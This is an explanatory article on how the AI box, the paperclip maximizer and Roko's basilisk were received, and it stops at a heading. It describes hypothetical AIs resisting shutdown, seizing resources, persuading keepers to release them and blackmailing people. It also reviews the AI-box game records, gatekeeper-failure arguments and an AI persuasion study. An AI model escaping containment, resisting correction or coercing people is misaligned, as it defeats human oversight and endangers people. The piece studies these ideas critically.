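# How the public, journalists and researchers have received AI risk thought experiments

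## Three thought experiments and the arguments behind them

A thought experiment is an imagined case used to test or illustrate a claim. People who worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have relied heavily on such cases, partly because the machines that worried them most did not exist when they began to write. Three of their thought experiments reached a wide public. In the AI box, a confined AI talks its keeper into releasing it. The paperclip maximizer is an AI that destroys everything people value while pursuing its only goal, making paperclips. Roko's basilisk is a future AI that punishes people who knew it could exist but did not help create it.

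All three thought experiments assume a superintelligence. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines this as an intellect that far exceeds the most capable humans in nearly everything minds do, including scientific invention, good judgement and dealing with other people. By this definition, the chess computer Deep Blue, corporations and the scientific community are not superintelligences. Bostrom's name recurs, as does that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who in 2009 founded LessWrong, a web forum for people interested in reasoning, decision theory and AI risk.

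### The AI box

In one thought experiment, programmers have built a machine far more intelligent than themselves and do not yet trust it. They keep it on sealed hardware, where it can affect the outside world only by exchanging text with them. The machine cannot break the seal, but over some hours it persuades one of the programmers to release it.

The AI-box experiment answers the proposal that an AI's builders keep it sealed off until they are convinced it is safe. In *AI-Box Experiments*, a July mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (2002) presented the argument as a dialogue that he expected readers to find familiar. One speaker makes the proposal. The other replies that it might work for an AI less capable than a human, but that a more capable one would persuade its keepers to let it out, and that securing the box does not help when the weak point is a person. The first speaker cannot imagine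 any words that would have this effect, since a keeper can always say no. The second offers to test this in a private chat of at least two hours, in which one person plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who decides whether to release it and receives ten dollars if the AI fails.

A keeper who can think of no argument that would persuade him has learned little about the arguments available to a mind that is, by assumption, far better at finding them. But the opposing view also assumes that, for any given keeper, some sequence of words would persuade him. If none exists, greater intelligence will not help the AI find one. Yudkowsky's post listed two games already played, and a year later Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's work as "preliminary experimental evidence" that a superintelligence with only a text interface might talk its way out.

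The claim also covers only persuasion. A program could escape without persuading anybody by finding a technical flaw in its sandbox (a closed computing environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems). The story doesn't explain why the AI would want to leave, but the paperclip thought experiment offers a reason.

### The paperclip maximizer

*Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Angela Chen, 2014) described the paperclip thought experiment to general readers in the same year that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared. In Chen's version, engineers give a machine the goal of getting as many paperclips as possible. It starts by collecting them, then works out that it would get more if it were smarter, so it improves its own algorithm. It buys paperclips, steals them, and perhaps ends by turning the whole earth into a paperclip factory. Chen credits Bostrom with the idea,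 but LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* traces it to a message by Yudkowsky on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

Bostrom's 2003 paper uses the paperclip example twice. It first appears in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. Bostrom writes that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. One might serve humanity with no wish to rebel, while another might have the sole goal of manufacturing paperclips and would resist any attempt to change it. He later describes an accident in which a well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine transforms "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip manufacturing facilities.

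The story combines two claims that need separate defence. One is that great capability does not guarantee humane goals, which philosophers of AI call the orthogonality thesis. According to Chen, Bostrom blamed science fiction for the opposing idea that disaster requires a hostile organization to program software to conquer the world. Paperclips suit the story because nobody has strong feelings about them, whereas readers could blame the war if the machine had been told to win one. More respectable goals are no safer in principle. LessWrong gives the examples of an AI that might convert all available matter into computers to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and an AI that only had to eliminate cancer and could do so by eliminating people.

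The other claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it for any agent with a coherent set of goals, and lists the means as self-preservation, self-enhancement, rationality and resources. In the paperclip case, the machine has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it would then make no more paperclips. It also has a reason to improve itself, because a more capable machine makes more paperclips. Metal, energy and land would help too, and human beings need these to stay alive. None of this requires the machine to dislike anyone. Instrumental convergence also gives the AI in the box story a motive to escape, which the story itself lacks, because almost any goal would give a confined AI some use for the world outside.

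A reader may still wonder why so clever a machine would not notice that its goal is absurd and drop it. Bostrom's answer is that an agent judges its options by the goals it holds at the time. If it wants X, and if becoming an agent that wants Y would make X less likely, then it has no reason to change. He actually used this argument to reach a hopeful conclusion, that a superintelligence which starts out friendly will stay friendly, but the reasoning protects a bad goal just as well. He also limited it to agents with a clearly identifiable top goal. Humans, with their competing drives and ideals, may have none, and he said that the argument need not apply to them. It is therefore a fair reply to the paperclip story that an AI with a similarly untidy set of motives would fall outside it. The story shows what a single-minded maximizer would do, and leaves open how likely anyone is to build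 one. (Yudkowsky has since put the intended lesson differently, as a warning about goals that arise inside an AI without anyone having chosen them.)

### Roko's basilisk

Some decades from now, a benevolent superintelligence comes to power and sets out to end disease and war. It also punishes people from the past who understood how much depended on its creation but gave less than they could have. If they have died, it punishes simulations of them. It does this because people who expected such punishment before it existed would have worked harder to create it. The threat applies only to people who have thought of such an AI, which includes anyone who has just heard the story.

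A LessWrong user with the name Roko posted the idea in July 2010. The basilisk of legend kills with a glance, and David Langford's science fiction story "BLIT" (1988) had already borrowed the word for an image that harms whoever sees it. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, the forum's own later account, and the article of the same name on RationalWiki, a website critical of the forum, agree on most of the reasoning. One can set it out as five premises:

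- A superintelligence will come to exist, and its aims will be benevolent. Roko had in mind an AI that follows humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what people would want after moral progress of a kind they would endorse.
- This AI would prefer to have existed sooner, because people suffer and die in the meantime. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* gives the toll as more than 150,000 deaths a day.
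- It could predict how particular people would respond to a threat, and could punish either those people or simulations that they would regard as themselves.
- People alive today can foresee the threat in enough detail for it to change what they do.
- The AI would carry out the threat, even though the conduct it wanted to influence lies in its past.

Roko wrote that, if all of this holds, the AI might have committed in advance to punish every potential donor who knew about existential risks (risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) and gave less than their whole disposable income. Rob Bensinger (2015) points out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* that Roko offered this as a reason against building an AI of that design.

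The premise that the AI would carry out its threat looks the weakest. Roko supported it with decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

### Acausal blackmail

The background is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. LessWrong uses these payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $10 each | You get $0, the other gets $15 |
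| **You defect** | You get $15, the other gets $0 | $1 each |

You do better by defecting whatever the other player does. If they cooperate, you get $15 instead of $10, and if they defect, you get $1 instead of nothing. Both players can see this, so both defect and get $1 each, although they would have got $10 each by cooperating.

Now suppose that the other player is an exact copy of you. You will both make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each and $1 each. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its act would cause, so you should still defect, because your move does not cause your copy's move. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reject that advice in *Functional Decision Theory*. They argue that an agent should choose the output of its reasoning that would have the best results, given that its copy reasons the same way, which here means cooperating.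 Timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's that was available to Roko, gives the same result when both players follow it and know that they do.

An accurate enough prediction can take the place of an exact copy, as in Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle that Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss. You can take a closed box alone or take it along with a visible $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she expected you to leave the $1,000. People who leave it average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000, even though the contents of the box are already fixed when they choose.

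Computer programs can go further and read each other's code. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other. Each would cooperate if it found a proof that both do, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, turns that conditional fact into a proof that they do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) used this kind of reasoning to construct programs that cooperate without having identical code and that never cooperate with an opponent that defects. These programs exchange no messages during the game. Writers on LessWrong call such arrangements acausal, because neither party's choice causes the other's.

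Roko noticed that a threat might work in the same way. In LessWrong's example, Alice lives now and Bob will exist later. Alice knows Bob's source code and can see from it that Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she does not. This gives her a reason to pay, even though Bob has never contacted her. Acausal blackmail is a supposed threat of this kind, from an agent that cannot contact its target. It works only because the target predicts what the agent would do.

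An example with invented numbers shows how the blackmail differs from cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that if Alice pays, she loses 10 units and Bob gains 10, and that if Bob punishes her, she loses 100 and he loses 1. If Alice responds to threats, she pays to avoid the larger loss, and Bob gains 10 without punishing her. If she refuses whatever he threatens, he gains nothing from the threat and loses 1 by carrying it out, so if he can predict her refusal, he does better not to threaten her. Alice therefore benefits from being predictably unwilling to pay, whereas both players in the prisoner's dilemma benefit from being predictably cooperative. The threat depends on Alice and Bob predicting each other, but that mutual prediction also makes her refusal effective.

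### Objections to the basilisk

The best-known objection is that the AI would not follow through, because once it exists, punishment uses up resources and cannot bring its creation forward. In a 2014 Reddit comment that LessWrong reprints, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle. He also recognized that the objection relies on the same causal reasoning that recommends defecting against one's own copy in the prisoner's dilemma, so a person who rejects that reasoning there cannot simply fall back on it here. Critics who say only that the future cannot cause the past have not answered Roko's argument, which rejects that causal reasoning.

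Another objection is that people cannot know whether the AI would carry out its threat. A blackmailer would prefer that its target believe the threat and then not have to carry it out. The threat therefore has force only for a target who can verify that the AI really would punish, as Alice can by reading Bob's code. Levine observes that humans have only partial access to one another's intentions, through things like tone of voice and facial expression, and that they use contracts, treaties and audits to make commitments credible. None of these is available with a machine that does not yet exist. Yudkowsky wrote in the same comment that nobody on Earth, himself included, had the knowledge needed to expose themselves to such blackmail even if they tried, and RationalWiki likens a person modelling a superintelligence to an ant modelling a human. This seems the most damaging objection because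 it holds whichever decision theory turns out to be right.

A person might also just refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents who follow their theory resist extortion in blackmail problems, and LessWrong describes a credible commitment never to give in as apparently the best general response. But the theory is not fully settled. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a case where the blackmailer has a copy of an agent's original code and decides whether to strike by predicting what that copy would do. If the agent now rewrites itself to refuse all demands, the stolen copy stays the same, so the agent's best hope is that the copy would reason the same way and also decide to refuse. According to LessWrong, nobody has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, but nobody has shown that these theories give in to blackmail either.

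Critics have also disputed the remaining premises. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that tortures people could not count as benevolent, because torture violates the human values it is supposed to serve. Roko had granted that the punishment would be unjust but thought a utilitarian AI might inflict it anyway. RationalWiki questions whether enough information about a dead person would survive for an accurate simulation, and notes that the threat has no force for anyone who does not regard a simulated copy as themselves. It also cites the novelist Charles Stross, who argued that if an AI grows by improving its own design, people alive today contribute only very indirectly to its final form, and that blaming them for its lateness would be like blaming a tyrant's distant ancestor for the tyrant.

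RationalWiki lists about a dozen conditions that must all hold. As an illustration, if there were twelve independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of holding, all of them would hold about once in four thousand cases. Most critics would give several of them much lower odds. A low probability does not refute the argument by itself, because whoever tells the story can always make the punishment worse.

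### The comparison with Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that people should live as though God exists. If God exists, the reward is infinite, and if not, the believer has lost only a finite amount of time and effort. The basilisk argument has the same structure, but its penalty is finite. This makes it similar to Pascal's mugging, a later puzzle in which a stranger threatens an astronomical harm unless the victim hands over something small.

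In this example, again with invented figures, you would lose 10 units by helping to build the AI. There is a one-in-a-billion chance that an AI will exist which punishes people who did not help, and you would lose a trillion units if punished. The expected loss from refusing is a trillion divided by a billion, or 1,000 units. Because this is more than the 10 units you would lose by helping, you should help, according to the argument.

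A second possible AI, just as likely as the first, might impose the same penalty on people who did help. Refusing still carries an expected loss of 1,000, but helping now carries one of 1,010, which is the same 1,000 plus the 10 units given up by helping. The two threats cancel, so helping is worse by 10 units. Philosophers make the same reply to Pascal and call it the "many gods" objection, since one can imagine a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky raised the possibility of an opposing AI in the original discussion, and Roko accepted in 2020 that the basilisk fails for the same reason as the wager.

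The cancellation does not have to be exact, but it has to be close. With these figures, helping becomes the better choice again if the AI that punishes refusers is more likely than its rival by more than one in a hundred billion, which is one per cent of the probability assigned to either. A defender of the basilisk could claim a difference of that size, but justifying it would require more precise knowledge than anyone has about the motives of machines that nobody has designed.

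The comparison is misleading in one respect, because Pascal's calculation treats the chance of punishment as fixed regardless of what the believer does. The chance of a blackmail threat depends partly on how the target would respond, so refusal has a value that the arithmetic above leaves out.

The mugging also complicates the paperclip story. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), a stranger tells a paperclip maximizer that he controls an infinite universe and will eradicate paperclips throughout it unless the machine gives him a tiny amount of resources. The machine complies even if the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a trillion. It might therefore have reason to rewrite its own goals so that such threats no longer work, which would be an exception to Bostrom's rule that a rational agent does not change its final goal.

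### What reception covers

The reception of these arguments includes whether people accept them, who heard the stories and in what version, whether the stories frightened anyone, what songwriters and journalists made of them, and whether they changed anyone's opinion about AI. Scholars have also offered interpretations. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler treats the basilisk as a case of implicit religion, a term for secular commitments that take a religious form.

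The evidence is just as mixed. Role-played games record what a few volunteers did under rules they had agreed to. Forum archives preserve what people wrote, except for what moderators removed, but not the reactions of those who read without replying. Surveys and case reports can find people whom the basilisk distressed, though a survey that anyone may join is a poor measure of how common they are. Popular works and news reports show which parts of a story get repeated. Testing whether a story changes minds requires experiments in which some people see it and others don't. Surveys of AI researchers come closest to an expert judgment of the arguments, but a researcher can find the paperclip story silly and still accept instrumental convergence, so the results depend heavily on which of the two the researchers were asked about.

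## The AI-box games: rules, results and what they can show

Between 2002 and 2008 Yudkowsky played the confined AI in five games, and in three of them the gatekeeper let him out. His methods remain unknown because the players agreed to reveal only the outcome. Some readers took the results as proof that no box would hold a superintelligence, while others suspected a stunt or a fraud.

### Rules and results

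Under Yudkowsky's rules, the private chat lasts at least two hours, and the AI player may continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to listen. The players agree beforehand how much the AI player pays if the gatekeeper never gives in.

On paper, the rules make the gatekeeper's job easy. Gatekeepers may argue, refuse without giving a reason or step out of character, and they have the last word in any dispute about the rules. The AI player may lie but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and voluntarily. But gatekeepers must keep answering, may not consult friends, and must accept the AI player's account of the imaginary world, including the results of any tests they run on the AI. Yudkowsky did not intend the contest to be fair. He wrote that if one side turned out to have no chance, that would be a legitimate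 answer to the question in dispute.

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean played it in July, with $20 at stake. Both let the AI out. McFadzean's game lasted about four hours, according to Yudkowsky, well past the two-hour minimum. The full rules were written after these two games. The players had agreed only on secrecy and the minimum length, but Yudkowsky says he followed the restrictions on the AI player anyway.

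*Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes three more games, which Yudkowsky played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. In 2002 his policy had been to play only against people who proposed boxing as a safety measure and could not imagine an AI persuading them. The new challengers seemed to him just curious, but the money tempted him. After checking that they could afford to lose it, he won the first game, lost the next two and stopped playing. He wrote that he disliked the person he became when he started to lose, and that the effort and the defeat wrecked him for two days.

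Yudkowsky never added these games to his page of rules, which in July 2026 still listed only the two from 2002. Anyone who learns of the experiment there sees only his wins. *AI in a box* (Arepo, 2011), a forum post written three years after Yudkowsky reported his losses, still described two experiments that had both ended in the AI's release.

### Secrecy and the audience

In July 2002, a member of the mailing list asked to see the conversations, and Yudkowsky refused. He replied that if he published a transcript, everyone would read it and say it would not have convinced them. He argued that as long as advocates of boxing did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to conclude that it could not happen to them. He added that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password", a reference to the password that gives full control of a computer.

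The argument for secrecy has some merit, because an AI player chooses an approach to suit a particular gatekeeper, and a reader who would have resisted that approach might still have given in to another. But secrecy also hides what outsiders need to judge the result. A gatekeeper might give in because he is bored or wants the public to worry more about AI, and the announcement would look the same as if the AI player had persuaded him.

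With so little information, people judged the games by what they already thought of Yudkowsky. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Hal Finney (2002) told the list that he would never have believed people with a seemingly firm commitment could change their minds in two hours. Yudkowsky later reprinted, with evident pleasure, comments from users of the comedy forum Something Awful. One called him "the scariest person the internet has ever introduced me to", and another could not decide whether the tests were fake or Yudkowsky was an evil genius.

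The games drew suspicion as early as they drew awe. Michael Wiik, another list member, called the protocol ridiculous and asked what would happen if the AI player lied about following it. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper rules on any breach and announces the release, so an AI player could not cheat without the gatekeeper's consent. This answer deals with cheating by one player, but not with two players who agree to deceive everyone else. In Byzantine Laser's thread *The AI Box Experiment*, on a forum for the science-fiction role-playing game *Eclipse Phase*, a user who wrote "as a scientist" asked for any evidence that the games had taken place. Another user replied that he knew some of the people involved and thought them sincere, but conceded that readers would now have to judge his credibility too.

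The same problem came up on LessWrong, in the discussion of Timwi's *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011). Timwi thought an AI player could win by making threats in real life, and others pointed out that the rules forbid this. They also quoted Yudkowsky's one public hint, that he had used no special trick and no bribe and "just did it the hard way". Timwi replied that he could not know what had gone on in the chat until he saw it. Another user said that even a log would not settle the matter, because somebody could fake it.

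A third group wanted to play the game themselves. In 2013 one commenter noted that few people were willing to play the AI and that there was a "glut of prospective Gatekeepers". More than ten years later, would-be gatekeepers were still offering bets on LessWrong. One offered ten-to-one odds, with at least $10,000 of his own money against $1,000. An AI player with a one-in-ten chance of success would profit on average by accepting. He predicted that nobody would accept, and one reader who considered it declined because they expected to lose.

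### Later games

The most detailed reports of later games come from the LessWrong user Tuxedage. He lost his first game as the AI in January 2013, then reported two wins, one as the AI and one as gatekeeper, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. His rules required gatekeepers to read what the AI player wrote and forbade them to do anything else at the same time. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released him, had wanted to play because no argument that might work came to mind. Asked afterwards whether the decision still seemed right, SoundLogic said after some thought that it did not, but would not call it a momentary lapse because the state of mind had lasted quite a while. Someone who read the logs confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

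Tuxedage then chose two more opponents by the size of their bids and lost to both. Each paid $300 to play and would have owed $750 for a defeat. One of them, Alexei, had complained that people kept letting the AI out even though it was easy to refuse. Before the game, he gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning, while Tuxedage gave himself 90%. They then changed a rule in Alexei's favour, letting the gatekeeper rather than the AI player decide what was true in the imaginary world. Alexei held out for two and a half hours. The other opponent, who stayed anonymous, gave Tuxedage less than a 1% chance, while Tuxedage gave himself 85%. That opponent held out for five hours. If Tuxedage's estimates had been right, his chance of losing both games would have been about 1.5%.

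Both men won but came away less sure of themselves. Alexei thought he would have lost under the original rules, and the two men put Tuxedage's chances of beating an average person at 80% and 90%. Tuxedage wondered whether they were only justifying the money they had spent, and said he was not sure what his games proved. He later won again and reported a final record of three wins and three losses.

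*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes a game from the gatekeeper's side. The opponent was Ra, a housemate who played from another room. They bet no money and did not announce the game publicly in advance. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose, partly because the rules allow a gatekeeper to stop listening to the arguments and keep refusing. The game lasted about four hours and had felt like a "social marathon" by the time Datawitch typed the words releasing the AI. Datawitch concluded that a real superintelligence would win easily and that a person's mind is easier to get into than that person thinks.

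Datawitch also kept to the secrecy rule, explaining that the conversation contained things Datawitch would not want online and would have gone differently if the players had expected to publish it. Yudkowsky had not stressed this reason. Readers suggested, as a compromise, that a trusted third person read the log and answer a few questions, such as whether the gatekeeper let the AI out to spread the word about AI safety.

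### What five games can establish

Yudkowsky was released in three of his five games, a rate of 60%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. With a true rate of 15%, three or more releases in five games would still happen about one time in forty, and with a true rate of 95%, three or fewer would happen about as often.

Even this wide interval is valid only if the games were independent trials with gatekeepers drawn at random from some population, and they were not. Yudkowsky played the AI every time. The gatekeepers were volunteers who already followed the debate about AI, and at least one, McFadzean, knew that his predecessor had given in. Yudkowsky changed how he chose opponents between the second game and the third, and he stopped when he began to lose.

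Both of his losses came in the three games played for high stakes. Gatekeepers may resist better when their own money is at risk, but even if the stakes made no difference, there would be a three in ten chance of both losses falling among those three games.

Adding Tuxedage's six games brings the total to six releases in eleven games and narrows the interval to 23% to 83%. The narrower range is no more trustworthy, because people tend not to write up games that end as expected. Tuxedage believed in 2013 that he and Yudkowsky were almost the only people who had ever won as the AI, out of a great many games. In a comment on Datawitch's post, one reader said they had won as gatekeeper without reporting it, and wondered how many others had done the same. Another said they had won "with ease" in about 2015.

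None of this matters much to the claim Yudkowsky set out to refute, that no words could persuade a determined person, because a single genuine release refutes it however many games went the other way. His ambitions for the games varied. In a July 2002 reply to Colin Hales on the list, he said that disputes about the design of the box would be moot if one could "clearly demonstrate" that people cannot keep the AI in. His page of rules is more modest and describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". The modest description is right, since two gatekeepers did keep him in.

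If Yudkowsky can talk his way out of the box, a far more persuasive superintelligence presumably could too, but his failures are weak evidence about what such a machine could do. This inference also assumes that the gatekeeper in the game resembles a real one, which critics have questioned. Finney asked what the gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they let the AI out, and why they wanted to keep it in. He proposed that outsiders question them in public before the game, so that everyone could see how committed they were. Yudkowsky liked the idea and promised to suggest it next time. A reader of Datawitch's post objected more bluntly that Datawitch knew perfectly well that typing the words would not unleash anything on the world. The reader asked how the game could then show what someone would do who believed that it might.

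Datawitch replied that a real gatekeeper's job would be harder in other ways, because it would last for years instead of an evening and the opponent would not be a mere human. Both points seem correct, and the games do not show which difference is larger. They therefore cannot be used to estimate how often real gatekeepers would fail. They also cannot show what an AI would do, because in every game a human volunteer played the AI and had agreed to try to escape.

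### Prisoners and institutions

The most instructive objection to the games is that very few prisoners talk their way out of prison, though presumably many try. The *Eclipse Phase* player Arenamontanus, who passed on this argument from a colleague, explained that a prisoner has to convince a system. A prison can punish disloyal guards and require several people to approve a decision, so a group can be much harder to persuade than any one of its members. Byzantine Laser added that a guard who wanted to help would still have to get the prisoner past colleagues who had never spoken to him. Another player noted that prison psychologists talk to inmates all the time but do not hold the keys.

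Yudkowsky's rules exclude all of this. A single gatekeeper has the power and the right to release the AI, and may not insist that it also convince a committee. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (July 2002), Anders Sandberg suggested adding a committee and an audience, and thought of trying it with his gaming group. Yudkowsky was interested but asked him to report it as role-playing, in which both sides want a fair chance of winning. Yudkowsky's page of rules lists several versions with committees for other people to test, since he did not have the time. None of the published results comes from such a game.

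The usual reply is that a superintelligence would be harder to contain than a prisoner. Prisoners are about as clever as their guards, and a prison does not depend on their advice. The builders of a superintelligence would want to use its answers, so they could not simply stop listening to it. One player also pointed out that parole boards exist to be persuaded, and sometimes make mistakes. Arenamontanus himself doubted that a prison-like system would hold a superintelligence, and thought its designers would never know whether they were being too careful or not careful enough. These replies give reasons to distrust a committee, but they do not make the games any better as evidence against one. If each of three people would independently agree to a release 60% of the time, all three would agree only about 22% of the time. Members of a real committee would influence one another, so the true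 figure could be much higher or lower.

### A controlled test of AI persuasion

In the games, a person played the AI, but experiments have since tested real AI systems as persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four preregistered experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

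In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved participants' ratings relative to the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

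| Human persuaders | Number | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within one experiment, and the other leads from data pooled over all three.)

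Four of the debaters were world champions, they had all chosen the topics themselves, and the best of them could win £1,000. The coaching gave 43 of them about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their results improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

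When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Without those limits, it produced almost 300 words at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Most of the effect also faded among people who answered again five to ten months later. The shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by the human persuaders from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

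These results make it more credible that a machine can be more persuasive than skilled people over a text channel, which is one premise of the box argument. They do not measure how often a gatekeeper would give in. The participants had not resolved to resist, they earned nothing by keeping their original views, and nobody had warned them that an AI might be trying to change their minds. Most of the results are also average movements on a scale, which cannot be converted into a probability of release. The closest result to a yes-or-no decision comes from people who initially opposed a proposal. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group, but changing sides on a survey question had no consequences for them.

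The tie at human speed also matters for the box because the people who build a box control the channel and could slow it down. Slowing the channel offers only limited reassurance, because the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion and the systems in the study were not superintelligent.

Hackenburg and colleagues also withhold most of their transcripts, which often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. But they have published 24 sample conversations and enough data for others to recompute the results. The closest thing to an outside check on the AI-box games is the word of the few people who read Tuxedage's logs.

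## Roko's basilisk: the deleted post and how the story changed in retelling

Roko's basilisk began as a public post, unlike the AI-box conversations, which the players had agreed beforehand to keep private. Yudkowsky later deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. During the ban, most people who learned about the basilisk did so from outsiders. Copies of the main passages of the post and of Yudkowsky's first reply survive, so readers can check later accounts against them.

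### The post of 23 July 2010

The post was the second of a pair. Roko, then a prolific and respected contributor, had published the first, "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden", the day before. It was about donors to Yudkowsky's research organization, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). According to RationalWiki, Roko asked how a good altruist could give everything to the institute without feeling guilty about neglecting loved ones. Some donors' partners had threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money.

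The second post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", offered these donors a way out. It also gave them a new worry, because the AI might punish them for giving too little, while people who ignored the problem had nothing to fear. Roko wrote that the future might be a "living hell" for a large fraction of those already trying to reduce the risk, "say, the least generous half". He considered the obvious response of giving more, but thought that anyone who reasoned this way would become an even likelier target.

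Roko's solution was to buy a lottery ticket. It relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so a version of the buyer is certain to win somewhere. A buyer who has firmly committed to donating any winnings to AI research would therefore have kept his side of the bargain with the AI for the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked whether Roko was actually doing all this, he answered "sure".

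Part of Roko's idea predated his post. RationalWiki traces acausal blackmail to a March 2010 LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, who presented it as a consequence of timeless decision theory as Yudkowsky had described it at a workshop. By July, people at the institute, where Roko was an intern, were discussing something like the basilisk. Roko wrote in his post that one person there had worried about it so much that they had "terrible nightmares".

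### The reply, the deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied angrily in the comments, calling Roko an idiot and telling him, in capital letters, not to think about superintelligences in enough detail to give them a motive for blackmail. In the reply, which LessWrong reprints, he said he was banning the post because it might give people horrible nightmares and might give "distant superintelligences" a motive to carry out threats against people who imagined them closely enough. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try imagining them this way knew the necessary detail, and his answer to such threats was to ignore them.

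Eliezer Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and the whole discussion within four hours of the post going up. In the notice he left in its place, which RationalWiki preserves, he claimed that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He wrote that this would justify removing it even if nothing in the discussion were true, "which is hopefully the case".

Roko deleted all his posts and comments and left the forum. He came back briefly a few months later to say he wished he had never learned about these ideas, because they had given him the means to do himself great harm in a moment of carelessness. He put the probability of that harm at about one in 500.

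Moderators kept removing comments about the basilisk, and users who wanted to mention it resorted to hints. One of them tried blackmail, threatening to email right-wing bloggers whenever they saw a censored post, hoping to get harmful regulation passed that would make a catastrophe very slightly more likely. Yudkowsky did not give in, and he had advised people to respond the same way to blackmail by a superintelligence.

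### RationalWiki and Slate

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added some sentences about the affair to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor described an idea so horrible that the forum had to censor it to protect its readers' sanity, and wrote, "Yes they really do believe that." According to LessWrong, the editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. The passage grew into a separate article, which remained the main source of information about the basilisk for several years.

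RationalWiki's editors say they also wrote that article because distressed LessWrong readers had begun emailing them for help with an idea they were not allowed to discuss on LessWrong. The deleted comments had included many refutations, so the ban made it harder for frightened readers to find arguments against the idea.

The same editors made a serious case against the forum. The later version of RationalWiki's article grants that neither LessWrong nor its founder, Yudkowsky, advocates the basilisk, but argues that they advocate almost all of its premises, including timeless decision theory and the view that a copy of you is you. It also points out that LessWrong users often posted silly extrapolations of the forum's ideas, which other users would normally vote down and ignore. Yudkowsky's reaction to this one was so unusual that outsiders had good reason to report it.

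*posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), a June post on the community site MetaFilter, repeated RationalWiki's wording a month before a large magazine covered the basilisk. The post stated that Yudkowsky thought the basilisk would not work, but that he would not explain why because he did not consider open discussion of the subject provably safe.

David Auerbach's article in *Slate*, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", followed on 17 July 2014. Auerbach argued that people committed to timeless decision theory made the blackmail more likely by thinking about it, because an AI would threaten only people on whom threats worked. Despite the title, he did not claim that the AI was likely to exist. He wrote that Yudkowsky suppressed the subject because he thought the idea dangerous, not because he expected such an AI. This was fairly close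 to the explanation Yudkowsky himself gave less than a month later. The basilisk bothered Auerbach less than "people who believe themselves to have transcended conventional morality".

### Yudkowsky's explanation and the criticism of it

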